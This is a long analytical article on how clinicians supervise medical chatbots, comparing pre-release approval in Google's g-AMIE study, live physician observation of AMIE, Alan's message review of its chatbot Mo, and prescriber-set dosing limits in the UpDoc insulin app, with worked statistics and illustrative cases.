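Most of these criteria identify patients who might come to harm, but much less is known about which of the others will get better. Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which evaluates digital health products, told the committee that digital tools help most when people receive no other care. Her finding covers digital tools in general, and Torous objected that many of the studies had used waiting lists or inactive controls. The committee noted that nobody yet understands well how symptom severity,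 time spent with the software and outcomes are related.

Finding out who benefits from a treatment takes a much larger trial than finding out whether it works on average. Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot helps mild depression more than moderate depression, and half the participants fall into each group. The estimated effect in each group then has twice the variance of the overall estimate, and the difference between the two groups' effects has four times the variance. Detecting a difference as large as the average effect, with the same reliability, therefore takes about four times as many participants. For a trial the size of Rejoyn's, that means more than 1,500 participants instead of 386.

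If every trial leaves out people with suicidal thoughts, prescribers will go on excluding them without learning whether a well-supervised chatbot would have helped or harmed them. Trials could admit these patients gradually, starting with those at lower risk and having staff read every message. A separate trial could give one group of mildly depressed adults the chatbot after a clinician's assessment and another group direct access, then compare how many start treatment, recover or come to harm. This would test the effects of requiring a prescription, including the effect on people who never make an appointment.

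## Holding advice back until a clinician approves it

Approval before release is the strictest of the four forms of supervision. If a doctor has to read every reply before the patient does, the conversation stalls after each message. In a July 2025 study, Google researchers avoided these delays with a chatbot that asks all its questions in one sitting but gives the patient no advice. A doctor later reads the patient's answers, corrects the advice the chatbot has drafted, and sends it to the patient.

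g-AMIE is a "guardrailed" version of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), Google's research system for medical conversations. *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* (Stutz and Harris, 2025) explains that diagnosing and planning treatment for an individual are regulated activities, so a licensed professional must approve the diagnosis and plan before the patient hears them. Taking a history is easier to delegate. Separating the two lets a doctor make the decisions hours after the patient has answered the questions.

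### What the chatbot may not say

Under Google's rule, g-AMIE may not give "individualized medical advice", which means any diagnosis or management plan (tests, referrals and treatment) tailored to the patient. If a woman reports a burning pain in her stomach, g-AMIE may ask, "Does the pain get better or worse after you eat?" but may not say, "This sounds like an ulcer, so take omeprazole every morning."

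Many sentences fall between these two. In one consultation, g-AMIE told a patient who had given a blood pressure reading that a more detailed log would be helpful, "but for now, that's fine". A patient could easily take that as reassurance about the reading. The rater did not count it as definite advice, a grade reserved for replies that name a possible diagnosis, a test or a treatment plan.

Even people with medical training disagree about what counts as advice. Before the experiment, three medical students separately labelled 1,309 turns from 100 older AMIE conversations and agreed on only 80% of them. Any count of how often a chatbot gives advice before a clinician approves it therefore depends partly on who labels the turns.

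### From interview to approved message

The system uses several software agents, all running on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a language model that newer ones have long surpassed. The agent that talks to the patient starts by taking a general history. It then lists conditions that could explain the symptoms and asks questions to tell them apart, revising the list as it goes. When it is confident enough or reaches a limit on the number of turns, it gives the patient a summary, asks for corrections and invites questions. Finally, it explains that a doctor will review the conversation.

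During the interview, g-AMIE works out a diagnosis but does not share it with the patient. Forming a diagnosis lets it ask better questions than a fixed questionnaire would, but it could also accidentally reveal that diagnosis.

The final summary was important in one simulated case of a 47-year-old woman with stomach pain who had vomited twice. She didn't mention that the vomit looked like coffee grounds, a sign of bleeding in the stomach or nearby, until g-AMIE asked whether it had missed anything.

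A separate agent checks each reply before the patient sees it. Worried patients press for answers, and a model trained to be helpful may provide them, so the researchers didn't want to rely on instructions alone. If the checking agent finds individualised advice, it rewrites the reply, making at most three attempts because the patient is waiting. When the woman with stomach pain asked whether she might have cancer, g-AMIE answered that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities and that a doctor would send instructions by email.

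The model behind this check was right on 96% of the turns that the students had labelled. Those conversations averaged 13 turns, so it made about one mistake in every two conversations. Some of these mistakes would have been harmless, such as flagging a sentence that was allowed.

After the interview, a third agent writes up the case as a SOAP note, a standard format for medical records. The letters stand for:

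- Subjective: the patient's own account of the symptoms and medical history
- Objective: measurements such as temperature and blood pressure
- Assessment: the possible diagnoses, with reasons
- Plan: tests, treatments, referrals and follow-up

The agent writes the first two parts of the note before the others so that it can reason from an organised set of facts. It then uses the finished note and the transcript to draft a message to the patient in plain language.

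The doctor sees all of this on a screen that the researchers call the clinician cockpit. Ten outpatient doctors helped design it. The researchers asked them to think of the AI as a junior doctor checking in by text before finishing a visit, and gave them 20 minutes to sketch the screen they would want. They all wanted the SOAP format and access to the full conversation. They also wanted to be able to edit the notes.

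The finished screen lets the doctor edit any part of the note or the message. The doctor then either authorises the message or sends a different one asking the patient to return for another text consultation because information is missing. The screen has no button for phoning the patient or ordering a blood test.

### Sixty simulated consultations

The researchers tested g-AMIE on 60 invented cases, with trained actors playing the patients by text chat. Half the cases involved conditions that British guidance expects a physician assistant to handle independently, and half involved conditions that it doesn't. (Physician assistants are clinicians who diagnose and treat patients, usually with some supervision by a doctor.)

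Each actor played the same case three times: with g-AMIE, with an early-career primary care doctor, and with either a nurse practitioner or a physician assistant. The two comparison groups had 20 clinicians each. Like g-AMIE, they had to interview the patient without giving advice and then write a SOAP note and a draft message.

The supervisors were 20 other primary care doctors, each with more than five years' experience (the median was 12). All had supervised clinicians before. The researchers told them to act as if they would be responsible for what happened to the patient. Another 19 doctors then rated the results against an answer key for each case. Nobody told the actors, supervisors or raters which interviews g-AMIE had conducted, but its notes were so much longer than the clinicians' that some of them may have guessed.

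| Result | g-AMIE | Early-career doctors | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews that kept to the rule against advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Listed warning signs that the interviewer covered | 64% | 40% | 52% |
| Cases with the correct condition ranked first | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Items in the ideal plan that the note included | 39% | 33% | 34% |
| Draft messages that the supervisor approved, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
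| Cases in which the supervisor's edits improved the diagnosis | 7% | 20% | 17% |

Google's g-AMIE did better than both groups of clinicians on most of these measures. Its list of possible diagnoses included the correct condition in 92% of cases. Its plans were much weaker than its diagnoses, although still slightly better than the clinicians'. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model g-AMIE is built on, scored the diagnosis and plan rows, which could have biased those results in g-AMIE's favor, but the human raters also preferred its diagnoses and plans.

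g-AMIE gave advice in a tenth of its 60 interviews, usually once per interview, but the raters found no definite advice in any of them. They found definite advice in 15% of the early-career doctors' interviews and 5% of the other group's. Sixty interviews is a small sample for a safety claim. If g-AMIE gave definite advice in one interview out of every 20, the chance of seeing none in 60 would be about 5% (0.95 to the power of 60 is 0.046). A service that handled 10,000 patients a year could therefore give definite advice to hundreds of them without contradicting this result.

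About 12% of g-AMIE's notes also got something wrong or included something the patient hadn't said, compared with 21% of the early-career doctors' notes and 14% of the other group's. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked pain in the upper right abdomen and so ranked an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

### Why the comparison flatters g-AMIE

The researchers designed this way of working for an AI, and it was new to the clinicians. Doctors learn to form a theory while they ask questions and to tell the patient what they think. Here they had to keep their opinions to themselves, type everything and fill in a long form afterwards, without any training in the method. Unsurprisingly, they sometimes gave advice anyway. One doctor ended an interview about epilepsy drugs in pregnancy by ordering a blood test, which most patients would want their doctor to do.

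Stutz and Harris warn that the study probably underestimates clinicians considerably and doesn't show that g-AMIE outperforms them. They also point out that the nurse practitioners and physician assistants had more experience than the early-career doctors, so the gap between those two groups doesn't mean much either.

The use of actors probably also helped g-AMIE. Actors have a script with a known answer and stay until the interview is over, whereas real patients may forget their tablets, lose patience with the questions, or have several problems at once. Google also funded the study, and only one person rated each conversation for advice, even though the students had often disagreed.

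The most important finding for supervision is that a chatbot can take a thorough history while mostly withholding its conclusions. That finding still holds, because it doesn't depend on how well the clinicians did. A newer model would probably do even better, since language models have improved at following instructions and summarising.

### Did the doctors' approval make the advice better?

Across all three groups, supervisors saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections they read. In g-AMIE's cases, they changed the plan most often, and many of their edits only shortened its long notes. They also added tests and urgent referrals. They were consistently able to correct the invented details.

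Yet according to the raters, these edits improved g-AMIE's diagnosis in only 4 of the 60 cases and made it worse in 13. In the plan, the edits made the choice of tests worse but the follow-up better. The raters thought the supervisor had made the right decision about the message in only half of g-AMIE's cases. In another 43%, they thought the supervisor should have edited the message differently or left it alone, and in the rest, they thought there wasn't enough information to send it.

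The most worrying result is that raters graded 12 of the 60 g-AMIE cases as poor or very poor overall, judging everything from the interview to the supervisor's decision. "Poor" meant that the supervisor had missed a clinically significant error or made the wrong decision about the message, so by that standard approval failed in a fifth of cases. It failed more often when humans did the interviews, in 25% of cases for nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 35% for early-career doctors.

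Several things other than poor judgement by the supervisors could explain the disappointing edits. A very good draft has more room to get worse than to get better. The raters had an answer key that the supervisors lacked. A supervisor who deletes three unlikely diagnoses to make a note readable may lose marks for completeness without harming anybody. Some useful edits also have little effect on a diagnosis score. For the woman with the coffee-ground vomit, the supervisor added a paragraph telling her to go to hospital if the vomiting came back, which could save her life but doesn't affect whether "peptic ulcer" is at the top of the list. But the same supervisor left in an instruction to start an acid-reducing drug twice a day that didn't name the drug or the dose.

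The average effect of approval is also an incomplete measure of its value, because its main purpose is to stop the rare draft that would seriously hurt someone. If one draft in 500 is that dangerous, a study of 60 cases will probably include none and will record only the drawbacks of routine edits. Busy supervisors might still miss the dangerous draft, as they might with AI-drafted messages to patients, which can encourage automation bias. As chatbots improve, the average edit will probably help even less, so the case for approval will depend on whether it catches rare errors.

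### How much of the doctor's time it saves

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full consultation by text, so a doctor who could hold 12 text consultations in a day could review 20 g-AMIE cases. In the study, supervisors asked for another consultation in 4 of the 60 cases. If the doctor did those follow-ups personally and each took as long as an ordinary text consultation, the doctor could handle about 18 cases a day.

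The 40% saving is based on comparing the trial with full consultations timed in an earlier AMIE study with different doctors, so some of the difference may come from the doctors or the cases. Those consultations were also typed, which is slow. Compared with a spoken visit, in which a good doctor can cover a lot in ten minutes, the saving might be smaller or disappear.

In interviews, seven of the supervisors described editing as mentally demanding, partly because each note had to serve the patient, other clinicians and the billing department. Supervisors spent slightly longer on g-AMIE's cases than on the clinicians', probably because its notes were so long. They still preferred supervising g-AMIE, rating the experience as fair or better in 80% of cases. Shorter notes seem like an easy improvement, and the supervisors suggested others, including bullet points for the patient's history and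 more ways to follow up.

Having a clinician approve advice before it reaches patients could let a practice see perhaps 50% more patients with the same doctors. That would be valuable where waiting lists are long. But a doctor must still spend some time on every patient, so the practice could grow much further only by hiring more doctors.

### What the patient loses by waiting

The study did not measure how long patients would wait for advice, but we can estimate it by assuming that they finish their interviews at random times throughout the week and that doctors review each one as soon as they are on duty. If doctors worked only from nine to five on weekdays, about three quarters of patients would finish when no doctor was on duty. The average wait would be 15 hours, and someone who finished on Friday evening would wait until Monday. If doctors worked from eight in the morning until ten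 at night every day, the average would fall to about two hours. Both averages are a little high because patients write less overnight, but staffing hours clearly matter more than the speed of the software.

For many problems, the delay while a clinician reviews the advice is harmless. A patient with a six-week-old rash can wait until Monday, and would probably have waited longer for an appointment. A bladder infection can usually wait a few hours but shouldn't wait all weekend. Possible heart attacks and strokes, severe allergic reactions, heavy bleeding and plans for suicide can't wait at all.

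The case of the woman with stomach pain shows how the rule can delay urgent advice. Vomit that looks like coffee grounds can be a sign of bleeding, and many doctors would want to see her the same day. When she mentioned it, g-AMIE told her that it could be a sign of something significant, but that it couldn't recommend any tests and that instructions would arrive by email. The supervisor's warning about going to hospital was excellent advice, but in a real service she would have received it only after the review. If she had finished the interview on a Friday night, she could have been bleeding all weekend without that warning.

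Read strictly, the rule would hold back even "go to the emergency department now", because that is a plan tailored to the patient. The sensible solution is for doctors to authorise a few emergency instructions in advance, which the chatbot can send as soon as it detects certain symptoms, while alerting a clinician on call. The service then depends on the chatbot to recognise the emergency, a judgement that approval was meant to leave to doctors. All three groups in the study sometimes failed to recommend a video or in-person visit when the patient needed one, and g-AMIE covered only about two thirds of the listed warning signs, though no clinician would be expected to ask about all of them. It would be safer to have the chatbot send emergency instructions too readily and accept some unnecessary trips to hospital.

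Delay also limits what this design can do in mental health care. It could work well for a first psychiatric assessment, where a long history comes before any decision. It can't really deliver therapy, because the conversation itself is the treatment. A breathing exercise for a panic attack is useless if a clinician approves it the next morning. A therapy chatbot could wait for approval of a new treatment plan or a change in the number of sessions, but its moment-to-moment replies need some other form of supervision.

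### Later trials

Google doesn't seem to have published any results from using g-AMIE with real patients. *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) describes a study of AMIE itself in a primary care clinic, published in *The Lancet* in October 2026. In that study, however, a supervisor could interrupt the conversation.

Schaekermann and Chen (2026), in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, announced a larger, randomised trial comparing Google's AI with standard care for patients of Included Health, a US healthcare company. They didn't specify whether a doctor would approve the AI's advice before patients saw it. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* described the trial as ongoing in August 2026.

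Google DeepMind has also built an "AI co-clinician" that helps patients while doctors keep authority over their care. The Decoder reported that experienced doctors were still better than this system at spotting critical warning signs in simulated consultations. That is a reason for caution about g-AMIE's lead on warning signs, since the clinicians it was compared with were mostly less experienced.

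*AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits in ordinary practice, where clinicians saw an AI's suggested diagnoses before deciding on their own. They chose a diagnosis from the AI's list in 84% of visits and its top suggestion in 61%. These figures measure how often clinicians agreed with the AI after seeing its list, not how often either was right.

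Included Health has tried a design that avoids most of the waiting. Its assistant answers standard-risk questions immediately. In a seven-week pilot with half of the company's patients, staff read all the clinical conversations every day, after the assistant had answered. Included Health reports that unnecessary handoffs to humans for standard-risk questions fell by 65%.

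## Watching conversations live or reviewing them afterwards

If nobody has to approve a chatbot's replies, the patient gets answers in seconds, but a clinician can correct mistakes only after the patient has seen them. To keep that delay as short as possible, Google had a physician watch every conversation when it first tried AMIE on real patients. Alan, a French health insurer, gave its doctors 15 minutes to check each message from its chatbot, and has since moved towards checking only some of them.

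### A physician on every call

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE from April to November 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. Patients chatted with AMIE by text from home up to five days before an appointment for a new problem. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told them which conditions might explain their symptoms, worded as possibilities to discuss with their doctor.

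The study left out many of the hardest cases. Clinic staff had ruled out anyone who seemed to need emergency care. The hospital's ethics rules excluded pregnant patients, and the researchers excluded mental health complaints because they had never validated AMIE for psychiatric problems, even with actors. Participants needed a laptop or desktop computer because the supervision didn't work on a phone. The practice had 1,452 urgent appointments in those months, and 114 patients started a chat. The 100 who finished were younger than the clinic's usual urgent patients.

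Even this screening let two people through. Their appointment records gave one reason for the visit, but once they were talking to AMIE, they wanted to discuss something else, related to pregnancy in one case and mental health in the other. Both left the study partway through. Any service that excludes certain patients should expect this and needs a person or a system to notice it during the conversation.

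During each chat the patient shared their screen on a video call, and one of seven internal medicine physicians watched with the camera and microphone off. The physicians' training told them to interrupt if they saw any of the following:

- an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant emotional distress caused by talking to the AI
- potential for clinical harm, in the physician's own judgement
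- a request from the patient to stop

Only the criterion about clinical harm covers the quality of what AMIE writes, and the researchers deliberately kept it broad. That lets a physician act on a problem nobody foresaw, but it also makes the number of stops depend on how cautious each physician is. Only one physician watched each chat, so we can't tell whether another would have stopped a conversation that went ahead.

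When the chat ended, the physician came back on the call to answer the patient's concerns and correct any errors. A different clinician then saw the patient, and was supposed to read the transcript and AMIE's summary first. This could have served as a second check, but it often didn't happen. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, and in 16 of those they said they hadn't had a chance to read either document. AMIE wasn't connected to the clinic's record system, so research staff had to email the transcripts. A service that relies on the second clinician to find what the first one missed would have to make sure the second has a chance to read the documents before the appointment.

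### What the supervisors corrected

The supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations but spoke up about three. In one, the physician asked more about the patient's symptoms and ruled out an emergency. In another, the physician explained when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, the physician corrected the date of an operation that AMIE had said was still to come but the patient had already had.

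The wrong date is the only clear factual mistake. The other two corrections filled gaps in what AMIE had asked or explained about urgency, and such gaps can matter more than a wrong date. A clinician who reads the transcript the next day could find the same gaps, but would have to phone the patient to ask a question that a clinician watching live could ask in a minute.

Eight weeks after each appointment, three physicians who hadn't seen AMIE's output read the patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE's list of up to seven conditions included that diagnosis, or something very close to it, for 88 of the 98 patients (90%). It was in the top three for 73 patients (75%) and first for 55 (56%).

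For 52 of the patients, no test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so it rested on a clinician's judgement. Many of those clinicians had read AMIE's list before the visit and may have leaned towards it. This could partly explain why AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher for these patients than for the 46 with a confirming test.

AMIE also wrote a management plan for each patient, which the researchers didn't show to patients or clinicians. Physicians who compared these plans with the clinicians' own found them similar in safety and appropriateness, but worse in practicality and cost. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) points out that AMIE couldn't examine patients or read their medical records. The clinicians could do both, and also had AMIE's transcript.

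The raters weren't supposed to know who had written each plan, but they guessed in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, or about 70% of their guesses. This may have biased the ratings in either direction. Since the patients never saw the plans, the lack of safety stops doesn't show whether AMIE could safely give plans to patients.

The arrangement does not save physicians time. One physician sat through the whole chat and the debrief, and another then held the ordinary appointment. Supervisors also had to help some patients log in and share their screens, and older patients often needed long sessions because they typed slowly or took many medicines. Clinicians at the appointment who had read the transcript or summary found it helpful in 75% of cases, but the appointment would have to be shorter by the length of the whole chat to make up for the supervisor's time.

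Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the method is resource-intensive and present it as a gold standard for overseeing what a chatbot tells patients. That seems right for a first test on real patients. They also paused after the first ten patients to read all the transcripts before recruiting more, a step that takes few resources and is easy to copy.

### What no stops in 100 conversations can show

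This clean record calls for the same caution as g-AMIE's 60 interviews without definite advice, and there is a simple way to work out how much. Suppose that a fraction *p* of all such conversations would need stopping. If the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no stops in 100 is (1 − *p*)^100. This chance falls to 5% when

(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.03

If the true rate were above about 3%, a study of this size would have had less than a 5% chance of finding no events. This follows from the rule of three, which says that after *n* trials with no events, the upper 95% limit on the true rate is about 3/*n*. The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

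The data can't comfortably rule out a rate as high as three per cent. The real rate may be far lower, but showing that it is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 conversations without a stop, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000.

The limit is also higher if we count only the version of AMIE that finished the study. After 50 chats AMIE had become slow, so the researchers switched it from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash. They expected little loss of quality, and they were probably right. But the Flash version had a clean record of only about 50 conversations, which on its own puts the limit at 6%.

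The number of stops may also differ from the number of dangerous conversations. If supervisors would have stopped only half of the conversations that deserved it, the upper limit for dangerous conversations doubles, again to about 6%. Patients also knew that a physician was watching, which Brodeur and colleagues think probably discouraged them from challenging AMIE with things they had found on the internet. Such challenges can make a language model's answers less safe. Nobody in the study needed to go to an emergency department, so it didn't test whether AMIE would send patients there when necessary.

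For anyone planning a service, the three corrections are more useful than the zero. They suggest that a physician's presence changed what the patient heard in about 3% of conversations (95% confidence interval roughly 0.6% to 8.5%). A service needs someone to make those corrections, or it has to accept that patients will go without them.

### Fifteen minutes to read each message

Doctors supervised Alan's chatbot, Mo, without having to watch its conversations continuously. Members had been able to write to a doctor through a medical advice chat in Alan's app since 2020, and Alan added Mo to the service in 2024. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised experiment that ran for three weeks from 30 September that year. The models behind Mo are long out of date, but the way the doctors supervised it is still relevant.

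Members started 1,566 conversations while Mo was active. The software excluded 640 because they concerned insurance and paperwork or showed signs of mental distress, which Alan left to humans. In the remaining 926, Alan offered Mo to 474 patients chosen at random and gave the other 452 a doctor as usual. Of those offered Mo, 340 accepted and 298 completed a conversation with it.

A general practitioner had to rate each message from the chatbot Mo within 15 minutes after it appeared. One of the four ratings hid the message from the patient, and a doctor who chose it had to take over the chat. Doctors could also stop Mo at any time, and it would not resume. At the end, the doctor read the whole conversation and wrote to the patient to confirm or add to the advice.

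The doctors' supervision of Mo falls between live observation and review afterwards, probably closer to review. Mo typically answered in 12 seconds and patients in about a minute. Mo sent roughly four messages per conversation, so an ordinary chat could be over in five minutes. A doctor could therefore meet the deadline for every message and still not see the first one until the chat had ended. The study doesn't report how quickly the doctors looked. However, the final check-in meant that a doctor always wrote to the patient afterwards.

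Doctors approved of 95% of Mo's 1,265 messages, rated 45 as poor and hid 3, none of which caused harm. The doctors found inaccuracies in about 5% of the completed conversations, and potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one. They rated no conversation as dangerous overall, so by the rule of three the upper limit on the rate of dangerous conversations is about 1%. Alan later wrote in a public summary that no conversation had raised patient safety concerns, which is too generous given the one with potentially dangerous inaccuracies.

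These safety figures depend heavily on the supervisors, because the doctors responsible for catching Mo's errors also counted them. If a doctor overlooked a mistake, the message was counted as good. Nobody rated the ordinary doctors' conversations in the same way, so the experiment doesn't show whether Mo was safer than they were. A second doctor could have largely resolved both problems by rereading a random sample of both kinds of conversation without knowing what the first had decided.

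The random assignment does allow a comparison of how patients felt. Those offered Mo rated their overall satisfaction with the conversation 4.58 out of 5, compared with 4.42 in the other group, and found the information slightly clearer. Trust and empathy scores were almost identical. The differences are small, and only 17% of the patients offered Mo left a rating, compared with 24% of the others. A doctor also joined every completed chat, so the ratings don't show whether patients would have been just as happy with Mo alone.

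Alan funded the study and employed most of the researchers. They didn't measure the effect on doctors' workload, leaving that to later research, even though saving doctors' time is a major reason for having Mo. Reading four messages and writing a closing note may well be faster than conducting the chat.

### How Alan supervises Mo now

Mo has grown a lot since then. In November 2025, Alan's *Researching AI products* described it as a central companion that guides members around the company's services, and credited it with 30% of the traffic to video consultations. By May 2026, it was live for more than 500,000 members in France, according to Alan's *2026 Q1 Letter to shareholders* (2026). Alan's *2026 Q2 Letter to Shareholders* (2026) reports that it then became available to all the company's insured adults in the country during the second quarter. One in ten members who have tried it now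 use it every week.

Doctors no longer read all of Mo's answers. Under the terms of Alan's *Mo Beta Program* (13 March 2026), a separate AI system checks each answer after Mo has sent it and passes the conversation to a health professional if it detects a possible safety problem. Alan aims for a review within 15 minutes from 7 a.m. to midnight and within three hours overnight. The reviewer can phone the member or have Mo send a corrected message. Staff also read a random sample of about 0.5% of Mo's answers.

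The shareholder letters don't give the review rules for the wider launch, although the May letter says that Mo flags sensitive situations to a doctor. If the March rules still apply, clinicians never read most of the answers Mo gives patients. Mo's job has also changed, as Alan's terms now offer personalised guidance on mental health and say that Mo does not give diagnoses or treatment recommendations.

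The 2024 results therefore don't show whether the present service is safe, because they came from an arrangement in which a doctor read every message and spoke to every patient at the end. Safety now depends largely on the flagging system, and Alan gives no figure in the terms for how many dangerous answers that system misses. Staff are unlikely to find many of them through the random sample, since each answer the system wrongly passes has about a 1 in 200 chance of being included.

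This isn't necessarily reckless. A service of this size would need a very large staff of doctors to read every message, and today's language models make fewer mistakes than those of 2024. A flagging system may be better than a tired doctor at spotting some errors. But Alan could settle much of the doubt by having doctors read a few thousand unflagged answers and publishing the results.

### A wrong dose in the third message

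A hypothetical case illustrates the differences. A woman with rheumatoid arthritis takes methotrexate, a drug that patients with her condition take once a week because daily doses can be fatal. She took this week's dose on Sunday and has more tablets in her kitchen. On Monday at 8 pm she asks a chatbot about them, and at 8:03, in its third message, it tells her to take the same dose every day.

| Supervision | When a clinician sees the message | What she could have done by then |
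|---|---|---|
| A physician watches live, as in the AMIE study | 8:03 pm, when she does | Read it, and perhaps stood up |
| A doctor rates every message, as with Mo in 2024 | By 8:18 pm | Taken one extra dose |
| A doctor reads flagged messages, as in Mo's 2026 terms | By about 8:18 pm if the software flags it; otherwise probably never | Taken one extra dose, or gone on taking it daily |
| A clinician reads the day's conversations the next morning | Tuesday, 9 am | Taken one extra dose |
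| A clinician reads the week's conversations | The following Monday | Taken seven doses in a week instead of one |

A physician watching live has to interrupt at once to correct an error during the chat. The AMIE supervisors could also save a correction for the debrief, which is fine for a wrong operation date. Waiting is risky when the error is a wrong dose, because the patient may leave early or take the tablet during the chat. A service that uses live observation should tell its supervisors that any wrong dose is a reason to stop the chat.

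Under Mo's 2024 rules, the doctor might open the message at 8:15 and hide it. By then the patient has had twelve minutes to read it and may have closed the app, so hiding it achieves little unless the doctor also phones her. If the doctor reaches her before she goes to the kitchen, no harm is done. Otherwise, she has taken one extra dose and can get medical advice the same evening.

For this drug, reading the conversation the next morning is nearly as good as watching it live. It comes too late to prevent Monday's dose, but she wouldn't take the next one until Tuesday evening. Weekly review is dangerous because seven daily doses could kill her. Whoever sets the review interval should therefore ask how much harm the worst likely mistake could do before the next review.

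Other mistakes leave much less time. If the chatbot had told a man with diabetes to inject 40 units of fast-acting insulin instead of 4, his blood sugar could start to fall within half an hour. A doctor who saw the message after 15 minutes could still phone him, tell him to eat sugar and send an ambulance, but a doctor who first saw it the next morning might be too late to save his life.

All this assumes that the clinician notices the error and that the harm comes from one identifiable sentence. In mental health care, harm can instead build up slowly, as it did for Ms A. The AMIE and Mo studies can't show how well either form of supervision handles gradual harm, because both kept such patients away from the chatbot. In the Therabot trial, however, staff did read all the messages.

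The time of day also matters. In 2024 Mo worked only from 9 a.m. to 11 p.m., when doctors were on duty. Under the 2026 terms, a patient who asks about their insulin at 2 a.m. might wait until 5 a.m. for a doctor to see a flagged answer. A service without doctors on duty overnight could switch the chatbot off, as Alan used to do, or leave it on but prevent it from discussing doses.

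## Chatbots that act within limits set by the prescriber

If a prescriber decides in advance which doses are acceptable, a chatbot service can let software choose among them at night with no doctor on duty. UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin, works this way. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025 for prescription use only.

Doctors usually start insulin at a low dose and raise it until the patient's blood glucose falls to the target. This process, called titration, is slow in ordinary care. Nayak, Vakili and colleagues (2023) note in *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* that doctors typically adjust doses at clinic visits three to six months apart, and that most patients on insulin take doses that don't control their glucose.

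### Who does what in UpDoc

The clinician sets up the treatment in a web portal, according to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. The settings include the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the adjustment rule and the glucose targets. The clinician also decides how the app should respond to symptoms and to high or low readings that aren't emergencies.

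The patient then talks or types to a "Conversation Service", which collects glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken. A glucose meter can also send readings directly. The software applies the clinician's rule to these data, and the Conversation Service gives the patient the resulting instruction. The dosing logic is deterministic, so the same data always produce the same dose, however the patient or chatbot words the conversation.

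The company's summary, which the FDA (2025) published with its clearance letter, describes several safeguards. No single adjustment can exceed 20% unless the clinician chooses otherwise. Increases must be three to ten days apart, depending on the insulin. Decreases can happen daily, but repeated decreases trigger a review by the clinician.

### An invented rule over two weeks

Suppose a doctor starts a 58-year-old man on 10 units of long-acting insulin every evening. He measures his glucose each morning before breakfast, and the doctor wants it between 80 and 130 mg/dL. She sets this rule, which is only an illustration and not medical advice:

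- After every three readings, average them. If the average is above 130, add 2 units.
- Never exceed 14 units without asking the doctor.
- If any reading is below 70, have him eat something sweet, cut the dose by 2 units and start a new count of three.

| Days | Morning readings (mg/dL) | What happens | Evening dose afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 190, 182, 186 (average 186) | The software adds 2 units | 12 |
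| 4–6 | 172, 168, 161 (average 167) | The software adds 2 units | 14 |
| 7–9 | 150, 146, 142 (average 146) | The ceiling blocks an increase, and the software alerts the doctor | 14 |
| 10 | 144 | The doctor checks his records, raises the ceiling to 20 and allows the increase | 16 |
| 11–12 | 129, 122 | The software waits for a third reading | 16 |
| 13 | 66 | He eats something sweet, and the software cuts 2 units | 14 |
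| 14 | 118 | A new count begins | 14 |

The patient's dose changed four times in two weeks, and the doctor had to decide only one of those changes. In ordinary care, he might still be taking 10 units while waiting for his next appointment.

The software can calculate the wrong dose if it records a reading incorrectly. Suppose that on day 13 he says "sixty-six" and the software records 166. The average of the last three readings is then 139, so the rule raises his dose to 18 units when it should have cut it to 14. More urgently, he isn't told to eat something sweet. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) identifies such mistakes as the main remaining danger in this design, since the language model can't invent a dose but can pass on the wrong facts. Reading the number back to the patient would catch many of these errors, and a meter that sends its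 readings directly to the software avoids them.

The prescriber's own mistakes also matter more than they do when a doctor approves each message before release, because a wrong ceiling affects every dose until somebody notices, not just one message. A 10-unit dose that rises by 20% every three days could reach about 52 units in four weeks, after nine increases (10 × 1.2⁹). Without a sensible ceiling, that could happen to a man who reports taking his insulin but often skips it. His glucose stays high, so the dose keeps rising, and he is in serious danger on the first evening he injects it.

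The prescriber can't foresee everything, so if a patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't list, UpDoc locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. This will probably cause some unnecessary calls to the doctor about sore throats, but it is much safer than raising the insulin dose of someone who has started vomiting. It only works if the patient mentions the symptom.

### What the clearance rests on

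The FDA cleared UpDoc through its 510(k) process, which requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The company compared UpDoc with d-Nav, an earlier insulin dose calculator with the same intended use. The clinical studies section of the decision summary contains only the words "Not applicable".

The company instead submitted evidence about its software, its cybersecurity and whether people could use the product safely. Patients and clinicians tried the critical tasks, and the FDA was satisfied with the results. The decision summary doesn't say how many people took part or how often they made mistakes.

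This evidence reasonably supports the dose calculation. Nayak and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which patients safely adjusted their own insulin, and engineers can test a fixed rule very thoroughly. The comparison with d-Nav is much less informative about the conversation, because d-Nav's users enter their data on a keypad or send readings from a meter. UpDoc's rules also allow faster increases. On d-Nav, doses can rise at most once a week, so the same 10 units of long-acting insulin could reach only about 21 units in four weeks.

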